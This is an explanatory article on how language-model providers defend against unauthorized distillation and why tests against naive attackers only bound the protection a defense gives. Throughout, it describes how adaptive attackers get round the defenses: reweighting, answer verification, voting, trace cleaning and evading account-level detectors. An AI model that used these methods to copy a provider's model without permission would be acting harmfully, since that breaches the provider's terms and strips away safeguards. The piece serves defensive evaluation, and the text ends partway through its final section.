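# Testing defenses against model distillation: what a naive attacker's result shows about adaptive attackers

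## What is a distillation attack, and what makes an attacker naive or adaptive?

Distillation means training one machine learning model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the technique in 2015 as a way to compress a large model into a small one, and it has since become a routine part of building language models. A distillation attack is distillation done without the permission of the teacher's owner. The attacker never sees the teacher's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and needs only the text that an ordinary customer can get through an API, the interface that programs use to query a hosted model.

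A provider can respond by altering its text output so that a student model learns less from it. Researchers have mostly tested such defenses against a very simple attacker. To infer from those tests how the defenses would do against a cleverer attacker, we need to know how the attack works and what the tests measure.

### From prompts to a trained student

The attacker assembles a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. The attacker then fine-tunes a student on the resulting pairs, which means continuing the training of an existing model on this new material. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes as

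$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|}\log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is a prompt, $r_i$ is the teacher's reply to it, and $r_i^{(t)}$ is the reply's $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word). $P_S$ is the probability the student assigns to that token after reading the prompt and the reply so far. As training lowers the sum, the student becomes more likely to continue a text the way the teacher did. The formula has no term for correctness, so the student learns a wrong step or gibberish the same way it learns a sound argument. Several of the defenses depend on this.

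The experiments are small. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, a student with 3 billion (Llama-3.2-3B, which anyone can download) and two sets of math problems: GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. Later papers often used the same models and problems so that their results could be compared. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) did so with 5,231 GSM8K prompts.

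### Why a reasoning trace teaches more than an answer

Many teacher models write out their reasoning before they answer. Ma and colleagues define this reasoning trace as a sequence $(s_1, \ldots, s_k, a)$, where each $s$ is an intermediate step and $a$ is the final answer. If the answer to a word problem is 24, a student model trained only on the answer has one or two tokens to imitate and no information about the method. A trace supplies hundreds of tokens, most of which belong to small steps that each follow from the one before.

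The effect on GSM8K is large. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% after training on full traces and 5.2% after training on answers only. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Distillation Game* with three commercial teachers, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The same student scored 0.76% before any training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces. The question-and-answer pairs also taught the student what an answer should look like, but raised its score by less than three percentage points, so learning the format is unlikely to be the main reason traces helped.

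Training on traces gives a smaller advantage on other tasks. On MATH, Allouah and colleagues got 11.25% by training on questions and answers and 12% to 16% by training on traces. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that the success rate of students that operate websites fell from 41.5% to 33.6% without the teacher's reasoning, and to 31.0% and 26.8% with reasoning cut off partway. Traces may hardly matter for code. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) found that a student passed 93.9% of programming problems after training on replies without reasoning and 91.5% after training on full replies. Jiang's explanation is that a program already contains the logic of its own solution.

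### Permitted and unauthorized distillation

Most distillation is unobjectionable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives three examples: developers shrinking their own models, OpenAI's tools for customers who want custom versions of its models, and the Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo 3. An attack can use the same procedure. A brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also titled *Adversarial Distillation*, distinguishes attacks by their covert or indirect access to the model, which often breaches the provider's terms of use.

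Providers object that distillation lets a competitor cheaply obtain what they spent a great deal to develop. They also object that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues. Three US agencies raised the same concern in September 2026, when they accused Chinese companies of distilling American models at scale, MeriTalk reported. Savani and colleagues add that the threat of distillation gives providers a reason to hide reasoning that honest customers would like to read.

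### The kinds of defense

Providers and researchers have tried five broad approaches:

- Rewording replies. A second model paraphrases the teacher's reply, or rewrites its reasoning, before the customer sees it.
- Inserting wrong answers. For a random share of prompts, 5% to 30% in Jiang's tests, the provider substitutes a plausible but false solution. Researchers call this data poisoning.
- Withholding information. The provider strips out the reasoning, shows only a summary of it, or cuts replies off after a fixed number of tokens.
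- Altering word choice during generation. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), the method of Savani and colleagues, shifts the teacher's choice of each next token toward text that harms a student.
- Detecting and blocking accounts. The provider looks for signs of bulk collection in prompts, payment details, network addresses and request volume.

Account controls look for patterns across prompts, because a single prompt from an attacker usually looks like anyone else's. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, judge such a detector by how well it separates attack traffic from ordinary traffic, and they don't combine that result with those for other defenses in a single score. They also treat watermarks separately, because a hidden signal in the replies can help a provider recognize a student later without weakening it. Rewording, poisoning,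 withholding and altered word choice are all meant to make the student worse, so the same kind of experiment can test any of them.

### Naive, adaptive and defense-aware attackers

That experiment needs an attacker. Jiang's naive attacker queries each prompt once, keeps every reply verbatim and trains on all of them. Allouah and colleagues call this attacker a passive student. Libon and colleagues examined seven papers on output defenses and found that the evaluations in all seven assumed this attacker, often without saying so. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) still describes resilience against more capable attackers as underexplored.

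An adaptive attacker reacts to the replies it receives by asking again, dropping suspicious replies, editing the text, or training more heavily on some examples than on others. It can do all of this without knowing what the provider did. The attacker in *Antidistillation is Cheap* notices odd style and has another model rewrite the traces before training. Liu and colleagues' adaptive attackers paraphrase the replies, or translate them into French and back, without access to the defense's secret settings.

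A defense-aware attacker knows or infers which defense is in use and chooses a countermeasure to it. Jiang lists this approach among the stronger strategies that *DistillGuard* does not test. Others include consensus voting, which means asking the same question several times and keeping the most common answer, and answer verification, which means checking replies against known answers, solvers or tests and dropping those that fail.

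"Adaptive" thus covers anything from a find-and-replace to a tailored campaign, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, budget and access. Libon and colleagues define budget and access precisely. The query budget $Q$ is the number of calls the attacker can make to the teacher, and the data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts the attacker has. An interface profile records what the API permits, such as whether a customer can see token probabilities or supply the opening words of a reply.

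Many papers use one number for both the call budget $Q$ and the prompt budget $D$, as Liu and colleagues do with their standard 1,000 queries, even though an extra call costs a fee and an extra good prompt takes work to write. With 5,231 prompts and $Q = D$, the naive attacker uses the whole call budget on a single pass. With $Q = 2D$, an adaptive attacker can use the remaining 5,231 calls on the prompts that went badly. Libon and colleagues count everything the attacker does on their own computers as free, since the provider cannot control it. This understates the expense for an attacker who pays for a large model to rewrite thousands of traces, but it is fair for simple cleaning, which costs almost nothing.

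### One question through the pipeline

Allouah and colleagues print a GSM8K problem that shows where these attackers differ. The task is to find how many seats stay empty on a plane with 12 rows of eight seats if passengers may use only three quarters of the seats in each row. The undefended teacher's trace multiplies 12 by 8 to get 96 seats, takes three quarters of 8 to get 6 usable seats per row, multiplies that by 12 to get 72 usable seats, and subtracts to get 24. With ADS on, the teacher's printed reply contains no calculations and only restates the question, repeats one irrelevant word several times, and restates the question again.

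The naive attacker stores the question with the garbled reply and trains on the pair, which teaches the student to answer arithmetic questions with garbled text. An adaptive attacker can easily delete the repeated word, but in this case that leaves no solution. The attacker can also drop the pair, or ask the same question again, hoping for a better reply. A better reply is plausible because other ADS traces that Allouah and colleagues print are readable and correct. GSM8K includes answers, so an attacker who uses its prompts can automatically check each reply for the correct one, which here is 24. During training, the attacker can give the garbled pair very little weight, which is the only adaptation that Allouah and colleagues allow their own adaptive student.

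Other defenses can be bypassed in other ways. Suppose the provider poisons this question with a fluent but false solution that skips the final subtraction and ends at 72. Cleaning the text would not help, but a check against the known answer would expose the error, and so might a vote among several replies if most are sound. If the provider instead withholds the reasoning and returns only 24, the reply passes every check but doesn't show the method. A defense-aware attacker who recognizes this would skip voting, which takes extra calls, and look for the reasoning elsewhere, perhaps in the student's own attempts at the problem.

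### Two scores and two baselines

Researchers reduce each test to two numbers. The student score is the student's accuracy on fresh problems after training on defended replies. It measures leakage, so a higher figure is worse for the provider. The teacher score is the accuracy of the defended teacher, and it stands in for what customers still get. Ma and colleagues state the goal as a pair of inequalities:

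$$\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(S_R) > \delta, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}(T) - \mathrm{Acc}(T_R) \leq \epsilon$$

$S_{\text{clean}}$ is a student trained on the teacher's unmodified replies, and $S_R$ is a student trained on rewritten replies. $T$ is the teacher without the defense, and $T_R$ is the teacher with it. The provider wants a large $\delta$ and a small $\epsilon$.

In the left-hand inequality, protection is the student's loss relative to the undefended baseline, the score it would have reached by training on unmodified outputs. The undistilled baseline is the student's score before any training on the teacher's outputs. Allouah and colleagues found that, against a naive attacker on GSM8K, ADS lowered the student's score from about 57% to 34%, which is 23 points of protection, and lowered the teacher's score of 87% by 5 points. But this student began at 0.76%, so the attacker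 still keeps about three fifths of the gain available from distillation. If a student ends below its undistilled baseline, training on the teacher's outputs has made it worse, and an attacker who measures the result would discard those outputs and keep the original model.

Lowering the student's score is easy if the teacher's score does not matter, since a provider could send out noise. Savani and colleagues tried a mild version of this as a comparison, making the teacher's word choice more random. This pushed the student below its undistilled baseline only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%, whereas ADS did so with the teacher at 70%. Jiang's poisoning had a worse tradeoff on competition math, where giving false solutions to 30% of the prompts lowered the teacher's score by about 18 points and the student's by about one.

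Removing the reasoning had by far the largest effect in Jiang's tests, cutting the student's score on competition math from 67.8% to 31.4% and the teacher's from 78.4% to 12.6%. The teacher's drop is puzzling because the grader checks only the final answer, which should stay intact when the working is stripped from a finished reply. The stripping probably damaged many answers too. If so, bad answers as well as missing reasoning contributed to the student's low score.

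A high teacher score can overstate how useful the teacher's output is to customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is an insufficient test because customers also need fluent, usable reasoning. Ma and colleagues' best rewriting method looks close to ideal by their two inequalities, since on GSM8K the teacher rose from 88.8% to 91.6% while the student fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. But when Allouah and colleagues examined the published rewritten training data, they found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The student's 8.6% is close to the 5.2% that bare answers gave. Such short traces are enough for customers who want only the final number, but they leave almost no working for customers who want to check it.

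## Why is a test against a naive attacker said to give a bound?

*DistillGuard*, which Jiang released in March 2026, states most explicitly that a naive attacker's result gives a bound on what other attackers can achieve. Jiang tested nine defense settings against a naive attacker and argued that cleverer attackers could only do better. This is nearly true by definition. How much a provider can conclude from it depends on whether the defense failed or succeeded in the naive test, and on what "failed" means.

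### Jiang's experiment

The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 competition math problems, 3,000 Python programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests, such as creative writing and summaries. Jiang stored the replies and applied every defense to the same set, so that chance differences between batches of replies could not affect the comparison.

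The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Jiang chose a capable student, reasoning that a real attacker would not start from an untrained model. For each setting, Jiang fine-tuned a fresh copy with the same training configuration.

Three of the nine settings paraphrase the replies, at strengths ($\alpha$) from light rewording to a complete rewrite. Three replace 5%, 15% or 30% of the replies with false solutions. One removes the reasoning, and two cut replies off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. Jiang left out watermarks, detection of suspicious queries, and defenses that change how the teacher picks its words, so the study has no result for ADS.

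Jiang then gave each student three tests. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and its grader accepts any answer that is mathematically equivalent to the correct one. HumanEval+ contains 164 Python problems and runs the student's code against test cases. MT-Bench contains 80 multi-turn questions on subjects from role play to science, and a language model grades the replies from 1 to 10. Jiang used another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the grader and acknowledges that it may favor replies from its own model family.

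### Two ratios and their results

Jiang summarizes the scores with two ratios. For a benchmark $b$ with score $S_b$, distillation effectiveness (DE) and distillation cost (DC) are

$$\mathrm{DE}_b = \frac{S_b(\text{student, defended replies})}{S_b(\text{student, undefended replies})}, \qquad \mathrm{DC}_b = 1 - \frac{S_b(\text{teacher, defended})}{S_b(\text{teacher, undefended})}$$

A DE of 1 means the student did as well on defended replies as on undefended ones. DC is the share of the teacher's score that customers lose. The provider wants both to be low. In the table, DE is in parentheses after each student score, and the last column is the average DC over the three benchmarks.

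| Replies used for training | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Average DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 68.4 | 94.5 | 8.04 | – |
| Undefended | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrased, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 66.0 (0.973) | 92.7 (1.013) | 8.08 (0.985) | 0.030 |
| Paraphrased, $\alpha = 0.7$ | 63.4 (0.935) | 90.9 (0.993) | 8.24 (1.005) | 0.034 |
| Paraphrased, $\alpha = 1.0$ | 69.4 (1.024) | 90.2 (0.986) | 8.41 (1.026) | 0.070 |
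| 5% false | 66.6 (0.982) | 91.5 (1.000) | 7.84 (0.956) | 0.017 |
| 15% false | 65.6 (0.968) | 89.0 (0.973) | 7.75 (0.945) | 0.052 |
| 30% false | 66.6 (0.982) | 93.9 (1.026) | 7.63 (0.930) | 0.098 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 (0.463) | 93.9 (1.026) | 7.74 (0.944) | 0.311 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 (0.950) | 93.3 (1.020) | 8.10 (0.988) | 0.046 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 (0.994) | 89.0 (0.973) | 8.11 (0.989) | 0.014 |

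Of the 27 DE ratios (nine settings on three benchmarks), 26 lie between 0.930 and 1.026. The exception is the removal of reasoning, which gives 0.463 on MATH-500. The teacher's own accuracy on that benchmark fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, a DC of 0.839. The method of removal may explain part of that drop. Jiang's program searched for markers such as "the answer is", a boxed expression or an equals sign, and a search for equals signs could easily return an intermediate result. A more careful version might reduce accuracy less for customers.

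The other defenses hurt the teacher's performance less, though the loss was not always small. Paraphrasing lowered its HumanEval+ score by 9% to 12% because the rewording broke working code. False solutions lowered its MATH-500 score by 4%, 13% and 24% as their share rose. Jiang found no setting with both a low DE and a low DC, and attributes this to the provider's dilemma that a reply that helps a customer also helps a student. Jiang also argues that a paraphrase that stays correct and keeps the original's meaning should teach about as much as the original, but presents this as an observation from one setup, not a proof.

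Most of the small differences in the table are probably noise. Jiang trained one student per setting, with a fixed random seed, so the results don't show how much scores vary from run to run. On 500 questions, a score near 68% has a sampling error of about two points. On HumanEval+, the largest gap between a defended student and the undefended one is four problems out of 164. Jiang suggests that some defenses may have helped the student by acting as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, but chance is a simpler explanation. The clearest trend is on MT-Bench, where the score fell steadily as the share of false solutions rose.

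### A student with little to gain

The rest of the table should be read against its first row, which gives the student's scores before any training on the teacher's replies: 68.4% on MATH-500, 94.5% on HumanEval+ and 8.04 on MT-Bench. Training on undefended replies lowered the math score by 0.6 points and the coding score by 3 points, and raised the MT-Bench score by 0.16. Jiang reports this in an appendix and attributes the small benefit to the teacher and student coming from the same family.

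DE compares the defended student with the undefended one and does not account for the student's score before training. Putting the untrained student's scores into the formula gives ratios of 1.01, 1.03 and 0.98. A defense that stopped the student from learning anything, without harming it, would therefore have had a DE of about 1, which Jiang counts as a failure. On math and code, this experiment cannot distinguish a useless defense from a perfect one, because undefended replies gave the student no gain to block. The ratio would be far more informative in the GSM8K experiments of Allouah and colleagues, whose student started below 1% and had much to gain.

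MT-Bench is the only benchmark on which the student gained, but the gain of 0.16 points, on 80 questions with a possibly biased grader, is too small to show whether poisoning worked. Poisoning's DE of 0.930 to 0.956 suggests that it failed almost completely. Comparison with the undistilled baseline suggests instead that poisoning wiped out everything the student could have gained, because even with 5% false solutions the student ended below its starting score of 8.04.

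The starting scores also weaken the one apparent success. The student trained on answers without reasoning fell from 68.4% to 31.4% on MATH-500. Jiang's explanation is that the bare answers taught it to skip steps it used to write out. An attacker can discard that student and keep the original model.

Such a defense may still waste the attacker's money, a loss that student scores do not measure. *Antidistillation is Cheap* treats causing this loss as an aim, and proposes that providers keep sending altered replies to suspected attackers, who would find out only after training that the data were useless.

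### From the naive attacker to the strongest one

Jiang argues that voting, answer verification and defense-aware adaptation "can only improve upon the naive attacker's results". If so, a defense that fails against the naive attacker also fails against stronger ones.

A little notation makes the reasoning easier to check. Let $d$ be a defense and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of strategies open to an attacker with a given budget and access. Let $L(a, d)$ be the leakage under strategy $a$, and let $a_0$ be the naive strategy. If $a_0$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, then

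$$L(a_0, d) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L(a, d)$$

The leakage to a naive attacker is a lower bound on the leakage to the strongest attacker in any set that includes the naive one. An attacker who can use a clever method can usually also use the simple one, so their best result should be at least as good as the naive result.

Protection runs the other way. Let $B$ be the undefended baseline, held fixed, so that protection against strategy $a$ is $B - L(a, d)$. Subtracting both sides of the inequality from $B$ reverses it:

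$$B - \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L(a, d) \;\leq\; B - L(a_0, d)$$

The protection measured against the naive attacker is therefore an upper bound on the protection against the strongest one. On GSM8K, for example, ADS gave 23 points of protection against the naive student of Allouah and colleagues. Their adaptive student, which gave more weight to useful traces, reached 52% on the same replies. The undefended baseline is about 57%, so ADS gives at most about 5 points of protection against the strongest attacker. The protection could be lower still, because the 52% comes from only one strategy. Allouah and colleagues call it a lower bound on what a more capable attacker could recover.

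Their theory has the same nested structure. They give the student an adaptation budget $\rho$, which limits how far it may reweight the replies from how they were released. At $\rho = 0$ the student is naive. A larger budget adds options without removing any, so the most a student can extract never falls as $\rho$ grows.

The inequality applies to the best strategy in the set. Jiang's wording is too strong because it suggests that each of the named strategies must beat the naive one. When Allouah and colleagues tried their reweighting on undefended GSM8K traces, the adaptive student scored about half a point lower than the passive one. Voting or filtering could also do worse than the naive method in a particular case. The bound still holds because an attacker who notices this can go back to the naive method.

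Libon and colleagues object that Jiang mentions stronger attackers without formalizing what they can do. This omission has little effect on the lower bound on leakage, which holds for any set of strategies that includes the naive one. But finding out how high the leakage can go requires specifying the attacker's capabilities, because the maximum depends on how many calls the attacker can make and what the interface allows.

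### Upper bound or lower bound?

Jiang gives two incompatible directions for the bound. Jiang calls the naive test "a lower bound on defense effectiveness" in the threat model section, but calls the same measurements upper bounds on protection in the discussion and the list of limitations.

A naive attacker's result gives an upper bound on a defense's effect because a stronger attacker may lose less. When Jiang removed the reasoning, the naive student kept 46.3% of the undefended MATH-500 score, so the defense can be credited with a loss of at most 53.7%. A provider can't treat that figure as a lower bound on every attacker's loss, because an attacker who keeps the original student loses less.

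The name of Jiang's ratio probably contributed to the slip. "Distillation effectiveness" and "defense effectiveness" sound alike and share the initials DE, but one is high when the other is low. The naive result is a lower bound on distillation effectiveness, as long as the undefended score in the denominator stays fixed, but it is not a lower bound on defense effectiveness. The later passages are also slightly wrong, because they describe the DE figures themselves as upper bounds on protection. DE is the share of the score that the student keeps, so the upper bound on protection is $1 - \mathrm{DE}$. By "lower bound", Jiang may have meant only that resisting the naive attacker is the least a defense has to do. That is a fair description of the test, but a provider can't use it to estimate how much protection to expect.

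Research on image classifiers settled on the same direction for the bound years earlier. That field studies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to attack their own defenses to get an upper bound on robustness. They say a lower bound requires a mathematical proof that robustness cannot fall below some level.

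### What carries over to stronger attackers

Suppose a provider can tolerate leakage up to some level $t$. If the naive attacker's student scores above $t$, the strongest attacker's student does too, and the defense has failed against both. This holds as long as the strongest attacker can also use the naive strategy and the measured score is reliable. A researcher can therefore reject a defense without building an elaborate attack. Carlini and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two researchers tested defenses against an attacker who did not know that a defense was present, purely to show that some of the defenses failed even then. The two researchers later regretted not making that purpose explicit, and asked others not to cite their work as support for testing only against such an attacker.

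The inference also requires that the defense really failed against the naive attacker, and for much of *DistillGuard* that is in doubt. A defense leaks if the student gains about as much from defended replies as from undefended ones. Jiang's math and coding students had nothing to gain even from undefended replies, so their DE ratios near 1 do not establish that paraphrasing or poisoning leaks. Jiang's broader conclusion, that defenses of this type are generally insufficient, also rests on a single pair of models from one family and a single training set size. Jiang notes that distillation may be easier within a family, in which case the same defenses could look stronger between families. The bound compares attackers in one fixed setting, so it cannot extend a result to other models.

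A defense's success against a naive attacker does not imply success against an adaptive one. If the naive student scores below $t$, the highest score any attacker can reach may still be above or below $t$. As Carlini and colleagues write, "Defending against non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient." A provider who could accept 40% on GSM8K would have approved ADS because the passive student scored 34%, and would have been wrong by 12 points once the attacker reweighted the traces.

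The size of a naive attacker's success is also an unreliable guide to what a stronger attacker could achieve. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier's true risk as its average loss under the worst small change to each image. Any actual attack may miss the worst change, so it gives only a lower bound on that risk. The paper calls the shortfall "obscurity" and estimates it by attacking published defenses with stronger methods. On one set of images, PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% under the original type of attack to below 10% under the stronger attacks. Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier on attacked images, had kept only 47% on the same set but stayed just under that against the stronger attacks, so the weaker test had ranked the two defenses in the wrong order.

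Privacy research can bound leakage from above and below. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training and comes with a proof that limits how well any such attack can do, which gives an upper bound on leakage. Running an actual attack gives a lower bound. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defenses that had no such proof and were supported only by attack results. They found that earlier tests had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. Weak attacks explain only part of that error, because earlier tests also averaged over the whole dataset, while Aerni and colleagues measured the most vulnerable records. The nine settings in Jiang's study also lack a proof, so the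 available evidence gives only a lower bound on their leakage.

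## When does the inference from weak to strong attackers fail?

The inequality behind the bound is safe, because the best of several strategies cannot do worse than any one of them. A provider needs more than the inequality, however, to conclude that a defense which failed against a naive attacker will also fail against a stronger one. The inference depends on these conditions:

- The stronger attacker can tell which strategy works best.
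- Both attackers have the same budget, access and student model, and the provider's replies do not depend on how a customer behaves.
- The result is the student's score, not its ratio to a baseline that changes with the attacker.
- Undefended replies improve the student, so the defense has a gain to block.
- The measured failure is larger than chance variation.

### An elaborate attack that did worse

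A sophisticated attacker can still choose a bad strategy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense called TARS. It deletes sentences, such as plans and self-checks, that strongly influence the later steps of a reasoning trace, and leaves the final answer unchanged. The attacker asked the teacher each of 2,470 MATH problems four times and kept one reply per problem. Because deletion shortens a trace, the attacker preferred the longest correct reply, but chose a shorter one if that reply was cut off or mostly repetition. The attacker also removed any remaining repetition from the reply it kept.

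The student trained on these replies solved 9.03% of 2,480 test problems, while a student trained on one unselected reply per problem solved 11.85%. The attacker did worse despite making four times as many calls. A similar attack did work against ADS, where keeping the shortest correct reply raised the student's score from 7.94% to 10.52%.

Of the replies selected under TARS, 68.6% ended in the right answer, compared with 55.6% of the unselected ones. An attacker who judged the data by its accuracy would therefore have picked the worse training set. With 2,480 test problems, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two students is about 1.7 points, so the choice of test problems probably doesn't explain the drop. An unlucky training run might explain it, because Hartman and colleagues trained only one student per attack.

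The attacker could avoid this loss by training a student on each set of replies and comparing the students on held-out problems. The attacker still has all four replies to each problem and can go back to an unselected one. Libon and colleagues found a similar misstep in cleaning ADS traces. Deleting repetition helped the student, but also deleting words to which a language model assigned low probability made the result worse. An attacker who compared the two versions would skip the second step.

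Choices about what to ask are harder to reverse. If an attacker with 5,231 prompts and 5,231 calls repeats some questions, they must leave others out, and so don't collect the naive attacker's full dataset. When Libon and colleagues tried this against ADS, the students did about as well with repeated questions as without. Comparing strategies also requires a reliable test, which is easy to arrange for math problems with known answers but much harder for creative writing.

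### Unequal budgets and access

The naive strategy gives a lower bound only for attackers who could carry it out. A clever attacker with only 500 prompts cannot collect 5,231 replies, so their student may score lower than a naive student trained on that many.

Access can differ in the same way. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI returns summaries of its o-series models' reasoning instead of the full text. If a researcher runs the naive test on the full text, an attacker who sees only summaries may be unable to reach the same score by any method. Providers also change their interfaces. Anthropic used to let customers supply the opening words of a reply, but removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A result that relied on that option may not hold without it.

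The attacker's score also depends on the student model. Jiang's naive attacker started with a capable 7-billion-parameter model. An attacker who has to use a much smaller one may score lower, even with better data.

### Defenses that react to behavior

The discussion so far has assumed that the defense treats every customer alike. A reactive defense changes its replies based on what a customer has done, so an attacker's strategy affects the quality of the data the attacker collects.

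Suppose a provider gives normal replies to an account's first 6,000 calls and altered replies after that. A naive attacker with 5,231 prompts finishes before the limit and gets only normal replies. A second attacker sends each prompt five times in a row and takes a vote, which requires 26,155 calls. If this attacker works through the prompts in order, the first 1,200 get five normal replies each, and the other 4,031 get only altered ones. The naive attacker therefore gets normal replies to more than four times as many prompts.

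The lower bound on the strongest attacker's leakage still holds in this example, because an attacker with 26,155 calls could stop after one pass. But Jiang's claim that voting can only improve on the naive result is false here, because the extra calls trigger the defense and make voting do worse.

Several defenses use this principle. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier ones. PRADA raises an alarm when a series of queries has an unusual statistical pattern. QUEEN starts distorting a model's output probabilities once the sensitivity of an account's queries passes a threshold. D-ADD looks for malicious queries by comparing distributions account by account. The defense in *Antidistillation is Cheap* alters replies only for users whom a detector has flagged. It picks one of several writing styles for each request, so the same question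 can get replies in different styles. In one style, the reply digresses into an irrelevant problem, and in another, it starts with a wrong approach and then corrects it.

Lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS), a method from Diao and colleagues, reacts to attackers without identifying them. Language models usually choose words partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. LADS groups prompts by meaning and sets the seed from the prompt's group and the number of prompts the account has already sent from that group. An account never gets the same seed twice, so its replies vary as they normally would, but two accounts get the same seed when each sends its first prompt from the same group.

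Extra accounts usually help an attacker, but here they hurt. An attacker who asks a question five times from one account gets five independent replies and can learn something from a vote among them. If five new accounts each ask the question once, all five replies are identical, so the vote adds no information. However, Diao and colleagues expect a provider to notice a single account that collects a large dataset quickly.

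Their theory describes the loss in terms of sample size. Suppose $K$ accounts each collect $T$ replies. With ordinary sampling, a bound on the gap between the student's training error and its error on new data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. In the simplest version of LADS, where the model generates without prompts, every account receives the same $T$ replies, so the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times looser than with ordinary sampling.

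Researchers can miss such effects if they save a batch of replies and apply the defense afterwards, as Jiang did. This was harmless for Jiang's versions of paraphrasing, poisoning and withholding, because none of them depended on the customer's history. For a reactive defense, the same procedure could produce a naive score that no real customer could obtain. The experiments in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, by contrast, begin after the detector has flagged the attacker, so they don't cover an attacker the detector misses, who would get undefended replies and probably train a better student.

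### When leakage rises and the ratio falls

The bound applies to the student's score. Jiang's DE ratio also depends on the undefended student's score, and a better attack can raise both. Here is a hypothetical case:

| Attacker | Defended student | Undefended student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Adaptive | 45% | 60% | 0.75 |

The adaptive attacker ends up with a better model, yet the lower ratio makes the defense look stronger. With $L(a, d)$ for leakage as before, and $\varnothing$ for no defense, the ratio falls whenever

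$$\frac{L(a,\varnothing)}{L(a_0,\varnothing)} > \frac{L(a,d)}{L(a_0,d)}$$

that is, whenever the adaptation improves the undefended student by a larger factor than the defended one. In the example, the factors are $60/50 = 1.2$ and $45/40 = 1.125$.

Protection measured in points has the same problem. The adaptive student loses 15 points relative to its own undefended baseline, while the naive student loses 10 relative to its own. The naive result is an upper bound on protection only if the baseline is fixed at the naive student's undefended score of 50%, which leaves 5 points of protection against the adaptive attacker. The 5-point figure measures how far this attacker falls short of what a naive attacker could have reached without the defense. A provider deciding whether to pay for the defense should use the 15-point figure, because this attacker would have reached 60% without the defense.

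In the experiments on ADS, the undefended baseline barely changed. Allouah and colleagues found that reweighting left their undefended GSM8K student at about 57%, so the ratio for ADS rose along with leakage, from 0.60 to 0.91. Libon and colleagues also found that repeating questions made almost no difference when the teacher had no defense. The baseline could change more with a teacher that makes many mistakes. Jiang's undefended teacher got more than a fifth of the MATH-500 problems wrong, so answer verification might improve its undefended data too. Dividing every result by the naive attacker's undefended score avoids this problem, and in the example gives $45/50 = 0.90$.

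### A defense with no gain to block

Training on undefended replies did not help Jiang's math student, whose score on MATH-500 went from 68.4% to 67.8%. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the model's developers, lists a score of 75.5% on MATH for the same student before any such training. Relative to that figure, distillation lowered the student's score by almost eight points.

However, the two scores come from different tests. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the prompts and graders probably differed too. The fair comparison is therefore with Jiang's own measurement of the untrained student.

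The coding scores are another reason not to mix results from different setups. The developers report 84.8% on HumanEval, while Jiang reports 94.5% for the same untrained model on HumanEval+. HumanEval+ adds test cases to the same 164 problems, so a fixed set of programs cannot score higher on it than on HumanEval. The two evaluations must have differed in how they prompted the model or checked its code.

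Jiang's poisoning results raise another doubt about the coding test. Substituting false solutions at a rate of 30% should have made about 49 of the 164 programs wrong, but the teacher's score fell by only about two programs. Jiang suggests that much of the deliberately wrong code still worked. If the same was true of the training data, the coding student learned mostly from working programs, and its high score is weak evidence about the effect of poisoning.

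If training on the replies did not improve the student, "the defense failed" can mean only that the defended student did as well as the undefended one, or that the attacker ended up with a capable model. Both are true of Jiang's math student under paraphrasing. The second meaning is especially weak. If a provider sets its tolerance below the student's starting score, every defense fails because the attacker can always keep the original model.

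It is better to ask how much of the available gain the attacker kept. With $U$ for the undistilled baseline, $B$ for the undefended baseline and $L$ for the defended student's score, that share is

$$\frac{L - U}{B - U}$$

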